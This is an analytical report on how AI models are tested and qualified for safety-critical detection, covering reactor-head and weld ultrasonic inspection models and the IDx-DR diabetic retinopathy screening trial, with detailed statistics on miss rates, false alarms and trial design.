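The developer needs three separate sets of data. It trains the model on one and monitors progress with another. The qualification body designs and keeps the third, which the developer never sees. This guards against overfitting, where a model does well on examples used in its development but fails on new ones.

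Conventional qualification often tests the procedure in an open trial, in which the inspectors know where the flaws are, and tests the inspectors in a blind trial. With AI there is less for people to do, so ENIQ recommends a single blind trial for both purposes. The trial may include flaws smaller than those the model has to find. The model can miss these and still pass, but the results show how much margin it has.

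Using AI also changes which flaws count as worst cases. A flaw that is easy to see can still be hard for a neural network to detect if the training data contained few flaws like it. ENIQ suggests treating these under-represented types as worst cases, alongside flaws that return a weak signal. To choose the worst cases, the qualification body has to know what was in the training data as well as how sound travels through steel.

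ENIQ also recommends watching the false-alarm rate. Nearly all the data are harmless, so a model given unfamiliar data has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to miss a crack, and trouble should show up first as extra flags. EPRI gives an example from a US plant where inspectors had missed or misjudged cracks in several successive inspections. Most of the recordings came from an equipment set-up that was rare in the training data, and the model flagged 13% of them, far more than in the field trial. It also flagged every cracked region.

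The warning works only if unfamiliar data make the model flag more. A worn probe that weakened every signal might make it flag less and miss more flaws, so an unexplained fall in the flag rate deserves as much attention as a rise.

Trueflaw's chief executive, Iikka Virkkunen, and an employee of SQC are both listed as drafters of Recommended Practice 13. Trueflaw later had to meet this guidance, and SQC had to judge whether it did. The overlap is understandable because few people know both ultrasonic inspection and machine learning, but it is a reason to publish the results in detail.

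### The blind test

EPRI and Trueflaw trained the model on recordings from retired reactor heads, new heads not yet in service and mock-ups. These contained too few flaws, so the developers added virtual ones. All the flaws in the original recordings were axial, running along the tube. The model therefore learned about circumferential flaws, which run around the tube and could eventually sever it, only from virtual examples.

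This makes tests on physical circumferential flaws especially valuable. EPRI ran one before the Ringhals project, using more than five times as much data as a US procedure qualification requires. The specimens had axial, circumferential and slanting flaws, and the model flagged all the flawed regions. It also flagged between 13% and 59% of the data, which EPRI attributes to how densely the flaws were packed. When a model flags more than half of a specimen, some flags would land on flaws by chance, so finding every flaw is weaker evidence of its ability to detect them.

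Vattenfall, which runs Ringhals, wanted the AI to screen all the data before analysts looked at any. Leif Esp, an EPRI manager who worked on the project, called this "kind of an aggressive first step". Ringhals had no suitable mock-ups, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and SQC examined and approved them. The Swedish process kept both an open and a blind stage.

In the blind stage, the AI had to flag every known flaw before any analyst could start, and it did. The analysts then took their own test, with access to both the complete data and the AI's flags, and all of them passed.

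Neither EPRI Journal nor Trueflaw says how many flaws were in the blind test, and the strength of the result depends on that number. With 10 flaws, a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. With 29, it would rule out miss rates above 10%, which meets NASA's 90/95 standard, and with 59, those above 5%. There may be a good reason for keeping the number secret. ENIQ tells qualification bodies not to reveal details of flaws in mock-ups they plan to use again, and a candidate who knew the total would know when to stop looking. But without the number, outsiders cannot tell how much of the case rests on the trial rather than on the technical justification.

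It also matters how similar the blind mock-ups were to those used in training. If the same workshop made both, the model could have learned a shortcut. SQC had the technical details and may have ruled this out, but the published accounts do not discuss it.

### Use at Ringhals and in the United States

During the first inspection, the analysts did not trust the AI and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing. In the second inspection, at another reactor, they relied on it from the start. In earlier field trials the AI had flagged about 3% of the data on average, so an analyst who reads only the flagged parts can skip the rest.

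Those days of double-checking showed that the model worked with real equipment on a real reactor. They showed little about its miss rate unless the head contained cracks, and EPRI does not report any. If there were none, a model that could not detect cracks would have agreed with the analysts just as well. The US field trial is slightly better evidence because it included some relevant indications, though EPRI does not say how many. The model flagged all of them across 78 penetrations, and the EPRI team reached the same conclusions as the plant's own inspectors while reading 141 m of data instead of 7 km.

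US plants can already use the model as a backup, which EPRI (2025) states needs no qualification as long as the official inspection goes ahead as usual. ENIQ is stricter, reasoning that the AI's results may influence an analyst who sees them, even when the two analyses are supposed to be independent. By August 2026 three US plants were using the model to oversee inspections.

For official inspections, EPRI proposed a qualification protocol in its 2022 brief. The qualification body would receive a frozen model, and then:

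1. Inspectors would collect the data in the usual way.
2. The model would process the data and flag regions for review.
3. The qualification body would check the flags. If the model had missed a single flawed region, the attempt would end there.
4. The candidate would review only the flagged regions, and the qualification body would grade the candidate on both misses and false alarms.

The last step is stricter than the test at Ringhals, where analysts could look at everything, and closer to how busy analysts are likely to use the tool. In February 2025 EPRI was still working on a protocol, and in August 2026 it was building a process to requalify a model whenever the algorithm changes. Such changes could be frequent. In tests of a related commercial product for inspecting welds, the vendor gave the NRC's researchers one model in April 2025 and another in July.

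### Replacing trials with argument

ENIQ does not specify how many test flaws a good technical justification is equivalent to. The qualification body may use statistics or its own judgement. Gandossi and Simola, who worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a Bayesian method for calculating this number. It starts with a stated belief about the detection rate and updates that belief with each result.

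They describe the belief by a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible detection rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape:

density at p ∝ p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Each flaw found adds 1 to a, and each miss adds 1 to b. Beta(1,1) is a flat line, which treats every detection rate as equally likely. It is meant to represent knowing nothing. After n flaws and no misses it becomes Beta(1 + n, 1), and the probability that the system detects at least 90% of such flaws is

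1 − 0.9^(1 + n).

This first exceeds 95% at n = 28. The classical calculation requires one more, 29, because the flat starting curve has the same effect on this formula as one flaw already found.

Now suppose that experts read the technical justification and decide that it is as convincing as ten successful trials. The starting belief becomes Beta(11,1), and 18 real flaws bring it to Beta(29,1), exactly where 28 flaws would have brought it from a flat start. The ten have a large effect even before the trial begins:

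| Credit for the justification | Starting belief | Probability of at least 90% detection before the trial | Flaws to find, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1,1) | 10% | 28 |
| 5 successes | Beta(6,1) | 47% | 23 |
| 10 successes | Beta(11,1) | 69% | 18 |
| 20 successes | Beta(21,1) | 89% | 8 |

Granting the ten successes means assuming, before any testing, a 69% probability that the system detects at least 90% of flaws. If the justification for granting them turns out to be worthless, finding 18 out of 18 flaws raises that probability to only 86%. A system that finds exactly 90% of flaws would pass the 18-flaw test 15% of the time, compared with 5% for the 28-flaw test.

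A justification can also make a system harder to qualify. In one of Gandossi and Simola's examples, experts judge a justification to be worth 30 trials but score its evidence of detection at only 91.5%. The model treats this as 27.45 successes and 2.55 misses. Qualification then requires detecting 45 flaws without a miss, more than if there were no justification. This is because someone who has good evidence that a system finds about 91.5% of flaws should be hard to convince that it finds at least 90%.

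The simpler version, which produces the figure of 18, counts a justification entirely as successes unless it reveals a definite limitation. Gandossi and Simola suggest giving a justification more credit when more resources went into it and it covers more kinds of evidence. This is a weakness, because a long justification can be wrong. They also warn about counting the same mistake twice. If an error in the justification leads the engineers to choose the wrong worst-case flaws, the trial will seem to confirm the error.

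### What could be worth ten flaws

Much of the usual justification uses physics to show that a crack will leave a readable signal in the data, but not that a neural network will recognise it. If 97% of cracks leave a readable signal and the network flags 92% of those, it finds only 89% of all cracks. Human analysts also overlook readable signals, as they did at the US plant with the missed cracks, so ENIQ's method has them qualify separately.

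Gandossi and Simola calculate that finding 10 out of 10 especially difficult flaws can be as convincing as finding 20 out of 20 average ones, assuming that all other flaws are at least as easy to find as the difficult ones. That assumption has to be tested for a neural network, because it might miss a large crack of an unfamiliar shape more often than a small, familiar one.

Virtual flaws are a good way to test whether a few difficult flaws can stand in for easier ones. A developer can take one flaw signal, gradually change its strength, angle and position or add noise, and record when the network stops flagging it. If detection falls smoothly as the signal weakens, with no unexpected gaps, there is some reason to believe they can. A mechanistic check could add evidence by showing that the flags depend on the arcs and broken lines that cracks produce. EPRI's analysts did something similar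 without looking inside the network when they recorded what had set off each flag in the field trial. About 56% of the flags came from the edge of the weld or from mechanical marks, which an inspector should look at anyway, and about 13% had no visible cause in the tube.

None of this would justify a credit of ten successes without some physical flaws that the developer had not used in training. The best candidates are those from the US plant and from EPRI's large mock-up test. The qualification body would have to count each crack only once, because some appear in several of the US plant's inspection recordings. It would also have to check that the results came from the frozen version, or run that version on the old recordings, which takes little work. If ten of the remaining flaws were varied, independent of the blind trial and included real circumferential cracks, a credit of ten would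 be reasonable. Gandossi and Simola suggest that experts ask how many extra flaws they would want in the trial if they had to do without the justification. For a network whose only training examples of circumferential cracks were virtual, some of those extra flaws should be circumferential.

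## What US laboratories found when they tested weld-inspection models

The NRC will have to decide what evidence to require before US plants can rely on AI in official inspections, and it has paid two government laboratories to study how such models fail. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested Box, a commercial system from Trueflaw, the company that helped develop the Ringhals model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained its own neural networks and varied the test conditions to see which affected the results.

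### Box and its false alarms

PNNL tested Box on dissimilar metal welds, which join two different metals, such as a carbon steel nozzle and a stainless steel pipe. These welds are hard to inspect because the metal's structure produces a lot of noise in the signal. Koskinen (2021) notes that a notch cut by an electric spark may be much easier to find in such a weld than a thermal fatigue crack, which repeated heating and cooling produces. Most of the flaws in PNNL's mock-ups were thermal fatigue cracks and only a few were notches, so the test was fairly demanding.

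Most of the mock-ups in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) were joints between a pipe and a nozzle, 30 to 36 cm across, and one was 91 cm across. Two had an extra layer of weld metal over the joint. Most of the flaws ran around the pipe. The team scanned the welds from both sides, using the same procedure that had produced Box's training data, so the test did not show how Box would perform with a different procedure.

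A senior inspector who knew where the flaws were then graded every flag. The first flag on a flaw counted as a detection, a flag on sound metal as a false call, and a flaw with no flag as a miss. The inspector discarded repeated flags on the same flaw and flags with a size of zero. In one example, Box raised six flags for two flaws. Two counted as detections and the inspector discarded the other four, but an analyst at a plant would still have to look at all six. Box gave too little location information for the team to set a fixed limit on how far a flag could be from a flaw, so the grading relied on the inspector's judgement.

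The model that PNNL received in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three. Three misses are 7.5% of 40, so it must have found 37 out of 40. The exact 95% interval for that result runs from 79.6% to 98.4%. At the lower limit, a model would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 37 or more, and at the upper limit, only a 2.5% chance of finding 37 or fewer. The team's slide gives 81.5% to 99.2% and does not name a method. The difference hardly matters, because both intervals extend well below 90%. To meet the 90/95 standard with three misses, Box would have needed a test with 76 flaws. (The 75 that AFGROW lists falls just short, because a detector that finds exactly 90% of flaws would pass such a test 5.04% of the time.)

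Both intervals also assume 40 different flaws. Elen and colleagues do not say whether they counted a flaw scanned from both sides once or twice. If they counted it twice, the test included fewer than 40 different flaws and the uncertainty is larger.

The slide also gives a "false call probability" of 44%, without saying what it is a share of. It lists a precision of 0.44, which means that 44% of Box's graded flags were correct and 56% were false, so the "false call probability" cannot be the share of flags that were false. With 37 detections, that precision implies about 84 flags, of which about 47 were false. The 44% may be the precision under another name, or a share of the sound places in the welds. The team did not count the sound places that Box passed correctly, so readers cannot calculate the specificity from its published results.

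A newer model found all 40 flaws but raised more false calls. The slides date it to June 2025, while a poster by Elen, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, dates it to July. Taken alone, that detection record would rule out miss rates above 7.2% and meet the 90/95 standard. But its results differed from the older model's on only three flaws. If the two models were equally good, all three differences would still favour the newer one one time in eight.

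Trueflaw could also have achieved the perfect score by lowering the model's alarm level, which would have increased false calls without making the model better at recognising cracks. To find out whether the newer model was better, PNNL would have to set the alarm levels so that both models raised the same number of false calls, then compare their misses. Elen lists further statistical measures, including POD curves, among the next steps.

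### Missing every flaw with 73% accuracy

Oak Ridge's network sorts ultrasonic images, each showing a slice through the metal, into flawed and sound. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, adapted a design that Trueflaw's Iikka Virkkunen had published with colleagues. They trained one version on images of a stainless steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 100 mm long and 30% of the plate's thickness in depth. The probe recorded roughly one image per millimetre, so the four cuts produced 406 images of flaws.

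At a conference in June 2025, the two laboratories presented tests of networks trained on this plate. In one test, on a section of pipe with three thermal fatigue cracks, the network labeled all 480 images "no flaw". Its accuracy was 73% because 352 of the images were sound, but it missed all 128 flaw images.

The other test used a whole pipe with three thermal fatigue cracks and four saw cuts. A network trained on data from the same plate flagged 262 of the 270 images with flaws, or 97%, and raised no false alarms on the 327 images without flaws.

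Accuracy is the share of all images that a network sorts correctly, so when most images show sound metal, it mainly reflects how the network handles those images. On one dissimilar metal weld, Sun and colleagues measured 85% accuracy for a network that found only 7% of the flaw images. Always answering "no flaw" would have scored 89%, because 712 of the weld's 804 images showed sound metal.

### Separating the causes

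In the Oak Ridge report, several tests on the same pipe section help to explain the zero. Each used training data that included the plate with four saw cuts.

| What changed | Flaw images found | Sound images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same type of probe and same processing as in training | 31% | 8% | 76% |
| Test images not adjusted for gain | 15% | 0% | 77% |
| Test images not cropped | 0% | 0% | 73% |
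| Different type of probe | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Second, similar plate added to the training data | 95% | 50% | 62% |

Accuracy was highest when the network missed 85% of the flaw images and lowest when it missed 5%.

Changing the probe was enough to reduce detection to zero. The network had trained on images from a shear-wave probe, and the new probe used longitudinal waves, which travel through metal differently and produced noisier images with extra echoes. Even when the new probe scanned the same cuts the network had trained on, the network detected them in only 35% of the images. The conference slides name two different probes beside the result of 0 out of 128, so a probe mismatch may explain that result too.

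The angle of the sound beam had a similar effect. A network trained on the plate at 45° detected no flaws at 60° or 70°. When tested at 45°, a network trained at 60° detected 99% of flaw images but flagged 84% of flaw-free images, while one trained at 70° detected 80% and flagged 4%. The network trained at 60° had the higher detection rate, but an analyst using it would have to check almost every image.

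The team had used different gains (the amount by which the instrument amplifies the signal) for different scans, so it rescaled all the images to the same level before training. When it skipped this step for the test images, detection fell from 83% to 28% on a second plate with similar saw cuts. On the whole pipe, detection rose slightly, from 89% to 94%, perhaps because the original echoes were already strong. Without cropping, which removes surface noise and repeated reflections, detection on the second plate fell to zero.

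These results show that changing how the software prepares the images can ruin a model's performance even if the model is frozen, with every number in the network unchanged. A qualification therefore has to cover the probe, the angle and the processing as well as the network. Sun and colleagues recommend recording such details as conditions of the qualification, so that anyone who changes one considers whether to test again.

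With the probe and processing matched, the network still found only 31% of the flaw images in the pipe section. The difference between cracks and saw cuts does not seem to be the main reason for this low rate. On the whole pipe, the same network found 83% to 100% of the images of each thermal fatigue crack and 72% to 100% of those of each saw cut, although its training data included no cracks. This also shows that a network trained on a flat plate can work on a pipe.

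Location probably mattered more. The cracks in the pipe section were on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to pass through the weld to reach them. The second plate had four saw cuts of almost the same size. The network detected the cut inside the weld in 54% of its images, and each of the other three in at least 91%.

The network had its lowest detection rate on the largest of the three cracks in the pipe section, which was 70 mm long and extended through 66% of the wall. It detected that crack in 16% of the crack's images, compared with 54% for the smallest, which was 13.5 mm long and extended through 12.5% of the wall. These rates don't support the further suggestion by Sun and colleagues that the cracks were hard to find because they were small. Three cracks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why a qualification body shouldn't assume that a network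 that finds a small crack will find every larger one.

Training on real cracks instead of saw cuts made the results worse. Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli (2024), in *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects*, report that networks trained on thermal fatigue cracks did poorly on both cracks and saw cuts. One network trained on the three cracks in the pipe section flagged every flaw image in the second plate, but also 99% of the images without flaws. On the whole pipe, it found no flaws.

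Another network was trained on the three cracks in the whole pipe. It detected the flaws in 92% of the images of saw cuts in that pipe, but in only 2%, 20% and 0% of the flaw images from the other three specimens. It had probably learned features of that particular pipe, a shortcut similar to those in medical images discussed in later sections. A developer who had divided the pipe's flaws between training and testing would have reported 92% and had no reason to suspect a problem. The Oak Ridge report therefore advises against using the same specimen for training and testing.

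### More images and more variety

Adding the second plate doubled the number of training images. On the pipe section, detection rose from 31% to 95%, but the share of flaw-free images flagged rose from 8% to 50%. On the whole pipe, detection rose from 89% to 94% and false alarms from 14% to 19%. Sun and colleagues do not consider this a substantial improvement. They point out that the new saw cuts were similar in size and position to the old ones, so the extra images added little variety.

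Adding a different kind of flaw to the training data helped more. The network trained on the pipe section's three cracks wrongly flagged 67% of the flaw-free images from the first plate and 99% from the second. After the team retrained it with the four saw cuts from the whole pipe, these false-alarm rates fell to 9% and 22%, and it still found 89% and 83% of the flaw images. The choice of cuts probably helped, because their signals resembled those from the plates.

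Developers can create some variety in training data artificially. *Anomaly Detection of Weld Flaws Using Ultrasonic B-scan Images and Autoencoder*, by Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, describes a network that learns what sound metal looks like and treats anything unusual as a possible flaw. The team made extra training images by slightly changing the position, size and strength of the signals in existing ones. This technique, called data augmentation, is simpler than the virtual flaws used at Ringhals. It may help such a network learn that small variations in sound metal are harmless.

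Elen and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen flaw image a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across different tests, the AUC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.98 before augmentation and from 0.97 to 0.999 afterwards.

That is a large gain, especially for the worst cases, but a high AUC doesn't ensure a sensible alarm level. The same slides report an anomaly-detection model that found 268 of 269 flaw images in the whole pipe but also flagged 183 of 327 sound ones. The ordinary network missed eight flaw images in the same pipe and flagged no sound ones. Augmentation also can't show how a network would respond to a probe or a weld unlike any in the original data.

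Some evidence suggests that careful processing can make up for a small training set. In *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 500 labelled samples from one weld specimen at a time and tested them on three others. They reduced each signal to a few informative features instead of giving the models only raw images, and reported good performance on the unfamiliar specimens. So the Oak Ridge failures do not show that such models can never carry over between specimens. They do show which conditions a test of any such model should vary, but not how often Box would fail, because Box had different training data.

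### How large these samples really are

The 270 flaw images from the whole pipe came from only seven flaws, so they were not independent tests. If they had been, eight misses would have ruled out a miss rate above about 5%. Even if the network had found all seven flaws, that would rule out only miss rates above 35%. The 128 images from the pipe section came from three cracks, all on the far side of the weld.

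More images of the same flaws would not have revealed this difference. A developer who tested only the whole pipe could have scanned it at ten times the resolution and become more confident in a figure close to 97%, while the network was missing everything in the pipe section. Pooling the two tests gives 262 out of 398, or 66%, which describes neither specimen. Reporting each specimen separately would at least show a regulator that something about the pipe section, the probe or the processing needed investigation.

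If a laboratory can add only a few more flaws, it should choose locations and inspection conditions that the earlier ones did not cover. Sun and colleagues propose a large shared collection with flaws of many sizes and in many locations. Developers could train models on part of it, and the test data would generally come from specimens not used in training.

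## The trial behind the first autonomous eye-disease detector

Makers of medical AI can often test on more real cases than makers of weld-inspection software, because recruiting people with a common disease is easier than growing cracks in metal. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. This disease occurs when diabetes damages the retina's small blood vessels, and more than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision to it each year. IDx-DR was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

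Staff at a family doctor's practice take the photographs. If the system reports more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient waits until the next screening. No specialist looks at the photographs, so nobody is likely to notice a miss at the time.

### A blind trial in family practices

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial on which the authorisation largely rested. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. They took two images of each eye, and the system checked the quality. After three failed attempts, they gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and could try three more times.

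A certified photographer then photographed the same eyes with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina. The photographer also used optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the thickness of the retina and so reveals swelling. Three readers at the independent Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs without seeing IDx-DR's output, and their majority verdict became the reference. A patient counted as diseased if at least one eye had reached a set level on a standard severity scale or had macular oedema, swelling at the centre of the retina.

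The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations, so the safeguards against interference matter. An outside contractor locked the system before the trial began, did all the maintenance and prevented IDx from accessing the results. The researchers fixed the endpoints and statistical tests in advance, with advice from the FDA, and did not analyse any results until the end.

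Each patient supplied four images, but the researchers counted each patient only once. The FDA now requires makers of other devices of this type to have a good reason for treating several samples from one person as independent.

Both IDx-DR and the reading centre produced a result for 819 patients. Of these, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them and missed 25. It correctly passed 556 of the other 621 and raised 65 false alarms. The raw detection rate, or sensitivity, was 87.4%, and the raw specificity was 89.5%. The statistical model the researchers had chosen in advance gives 87.2% and 90.7%. Only the 198 diseased patients provide evidence about misses, so the precision of the sensitivity estimate depends on their number.

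An almost identical version had found 97% of cases in a laboratory test, so the miss rate was about four times as high in the family practices. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons. In the laboratory test, experts had graded the same images the system analyzed, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. In the trial, the reference standard came from wider and better photographs, and the patients were less selected.

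IDx-DR has separate detectors for the tiny bulges in blood vessels, the bleeding and the fatty deposits that doctors look for, and another algorithm combines their outputs. This design gives some protection against shortcuts. It also helps explain why specificity was lower in patients under 65. The probable reason is that a shiny membrane in younger eyes can look like fatty deposits. But nobody could have predicted from the design that the system would miss one case in eight.

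### What the trial had to prove

For each measure, the researchers set a null value, which is the performance they had to rule out, and a higher goal, which they used to plan the trial's size.

| | Null value | Goal | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

To succeed, the trial had to show with 97.5% confidence that sensitivity was at least 75% and specificity at least 77.5%. This meant that the lower end of each 95% confidence interval had to be above its threshold, and both were.

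The published descriptions make the rule sound stricter than it was. Abràmoff and colleagues call 85% a "superiority endpoint" that the system exceeded. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA calls it a performance threshold. The estimate of 87.2% is above 85%, but the interval extends down to 81.8%, so the true rate could well be 82% or 83%. At the confidence level NASA uses for cracks, the result supports a claim of about 83% detection.

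IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 diseased patients, or 87%. It needed to find 161, or 81%, to rule out the null value. To show with the same confidence that its detection rate was above 85%, it would have needed to find 179, or 90%. A system that truly detects only 80% of cases would have passed the sensitivity test more than a third of the time.

Setting the null value below the goal kept the trial to a practical size. The researchers calculated that with 149 diseased patients, a system with a true detection rate of 85% would have at least an 85% chance of passing. If they had set the null value at 85%, they would have needed about 2,700 diseased patients to give a system with a true rate of 87% the same chance. At the rate of disease in this trial, they would have had to recruit more than 11,000 people.

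The difference between the two values also matters when data are missing. The reading centre could not fully grade 40 patients. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%. The sensitivity would have been below the goal, but the trial would still have succeeded.

### Enrolling patients at higher risk

Partway through the trial, the researchers began looking for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. A statistician who could not see the system's outputs or the disease grades decided when to start this step, called enrichment.

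Of the 819 patients, 319 came from enrichment, and 101 of those (32%) had more than mild disease. Among the other 500, 97 (19%) did. At that lower rate, only about 62 of 319 patients would have had more than mild disease, so enrichment added about 39 cases without enlarging the trial.

Because of the enrichment, the sample no longer represents an ordinary practice. Patients with poorly controlled blood sugar who don't have the target disease may still have mild damage that sets off false alarms. The researchers therefore used their model to estimate specificity without enrichment, which raised the figure from 89.5% to 90.7%.

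Enrichment may also inflate sensitivity by bringing in more advanced cases, which are easier to find. The FDA's summary describes the 87.2% sensitivity as corrected for enrichment, but Abràmoff and colleagues write that they planned no such correction for sensitivity, because finding more severe cases was the purpose of enrichment.

Based on the published counts, any distortion seems to have been small. Of the 198 patients with disease, 38 had sight-threatening disease, judging from the photographs, and IDx-DR detected 37 of them. It detected 136 of the other 160, or 85%. So even if an ordinary practice had no sight-threatening cases, the expected detection rate would fall by only about two percentage points. This calculation does not account for differences in severity among the 160.

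Predictive values also change with enrichment. In the trial, 25 of the 581 patients with a negative result (4.3%) had the disease. If 19% of patients had it, as in the group recruited without enrichment, about 3.3% of negative results would be wrong.

### The most severe cases

Missing moderate disease usually means a delay, but missing proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new blood vessels grow, can cost a patient their sight. IDx-DR found all 16 patients who had it. The formula from the 29-crack test shows how little this proves about rare misses:

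1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17.

| Disease | Found | Miss rates ruled out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All more than mild disease | 173 of 198 | Above 17% |
| Sight-threatening, judged from photographs | 37 of 38 | Above 12% |
| Sight-threatening, judged from photographs and OCT | 47 of 51 | Above 17% |
| Proliferative | 16 of 16 | Above 17% |

A perfect score on 16 patients is no better at ruling out a low detection rate than 25 misses among 198 patients. To support a claim of 90% detection for proliferative disease alone, IDx-DR would have had to detect 29 out of 29 cases, and the researchers would have needed about 1,500 patients with complete results to find that many cases. The argument that the system is safe for patients with the worst disease therefore relies partly on medical knowledge. Advanced retinopathy leaves more and larger marks on the retina, so a system that finds most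 moderate cases should do better on severe ones. The results are consistent with this, as IDx-DR caught every patient at or above a certain level of severity.

Swelling is harder to detect because a flat photograph may not show it. OCT scans revealed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. The reading centre had recognised it in only six of them from its photographs, while IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19. The three patients IDx-DR missed help explain why its result for sight-threatening disease looks worse when the scans are included.

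### Why 85% could be acceptable

The alternative to IDx-DR was often no examination. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* quotes the FDA official Malvina Eydelman as saying that roughly 50% of patients do not see an eye doctor every year. An eye doctor's examination can also miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye found 33%, 34% or 73% of cases, measured against the same severity scale.

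If half of 100 people with more than mild retinopathy see an eye doctor, and the doctor finds 73% of cases, existing care finds about 37. IDx-DR would flag 87 if all 100 took the test. But a system that found only half of the cases would also beat 37, so this comparison doesn't explain why the goal was to find 85% of cases instead of 60%. The trial paper says only that the goals reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements.

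The comparison would also come out differently in England, which invites people with diabetes to regular screening. Of those invited, 83% attended in 2017 to 2018, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026). The programme requires its human graders to find more than 85% of the cases that need referral. An AI system that replaced those graders would have few unexamined patients to help, so its misses would be much harder to justify.

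The FDA's second argument is that retinopathy usually progresses slowly and patients come back for more screening. But repeating the test on an unchanged eye would catch very few of the cases missed the first time, because the misses are not random. In a separate study, staff put 24 patients through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 got the same result every time. If each test missed 12.6% of cases at random, two tests would miss only 1.6%. Screening again a year later helps mainly because the disease may have become more visible, and it protects the patient only if that happens before serious damage.

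Critics can object that a negative result may reassure someone who needs care. The FDA expected annual eye examinations to catch some of the patients the system missed, yet it authorised the system because so many people skip those examinations. A negative result gives patients another reason to skip them.

The same 100 people give a rough estimate of this harm. IDx-DR would miss about 13 of them. Half of those, six or seven, would otherwise have seen an eye doctor, who would have found the disease in about five. So if every negative result kept a patient away from the eye doctor, about five people would lose a diagnosis that year. IDx-DR would also flag about 44 of the 50 people who were not seeing anyone. Those 44 benefit only if they go to the specialist, but the gain would exceed the loss if more than about one in nine did.

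Real patients seem to do much better than that, though not as well as hoped. Galindez, Wang and colleagues reviewed the records of 225 people screened with LumineticsCore in New Orleans and judged the system reliable (*Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*). But 29.8% of those with a positive result missed their specialist appointment. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend follow-up. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor.

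None of these results shows what people do after a false negative. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients with negative results, examine their eyes by another method and record whether they stopped seeing eye doctors.

A negative result can also mislead people about other diseases. IDx-DR looks only for retinopathy, and the FDA requires a warning that says so. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) compared screening by another system, RetinaLyze, with a full visit to an eye clinic in Denmark. The clinic's ophthalmologists noted other findings in 96 of 183 patients, including cataracts and possible signs of glaucoma. A patient who has the AI test instead of the clinic visit may not learn about such findings.

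### Ordinary clinics and unusable photographs

IDx-DR could not grade the photographs of 33 patients in the trial, even after drops to widen their pupils, and ten of them had more than mild disease. (The FDA's summary lists 38 ungraded patients, including the same ten.) The published sensitivity excludes all the ungraded patients. Counting the ten as misses would lower the raw detection rate from 87% to 83%. If all ten were referred to a specialist and counted as detected, it would rise to 88%. The FDA therefore tells doctors to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes practices at Johns Hopkins Medicine that did refer such patients.

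This safeguard depends on the system recognising a bad photograph. In the Danish study, two human checkers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable, but RetinaLyze rejected none. It found disease in 14 of the 19 images that had it (74%), and in 12 of 15 (80%) after the researchers removed the poor images. These numbers are too small to measure the effect of image quality, but the study shows how a system can report "no disease" on a photograph that a specialist would refuse to read.

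*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports a similar problem in public clinics in India. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the AI system identified only about four of those as ungradable. It detected 78.9% of the cases that needed referral and 26.5% of the cases of macular oedema. Many of the ungradable eyes had cataracts, which gave those patients another reason to see a doctor.

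A system can also reject too many images. Retinal Physician describes a study in Thailand in which an AI system rejected between 8% and 39% of images, partly because of poor lighting. Each rejection protects against a miss but adds a referral, and a clinic with few specialists may not be able to see everyone referred.

Results vary between studies partly because the studies define disease differently. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) reports a Dutch validation of IDx-DR that compared its output with the same specialists' grading under two sets of criteria. The system found 91% of referable cases under one set and 68% under the other. Anyone who requires a system to find 85% of cases therefore also has to specify how the reference readers will decide who has the disease.

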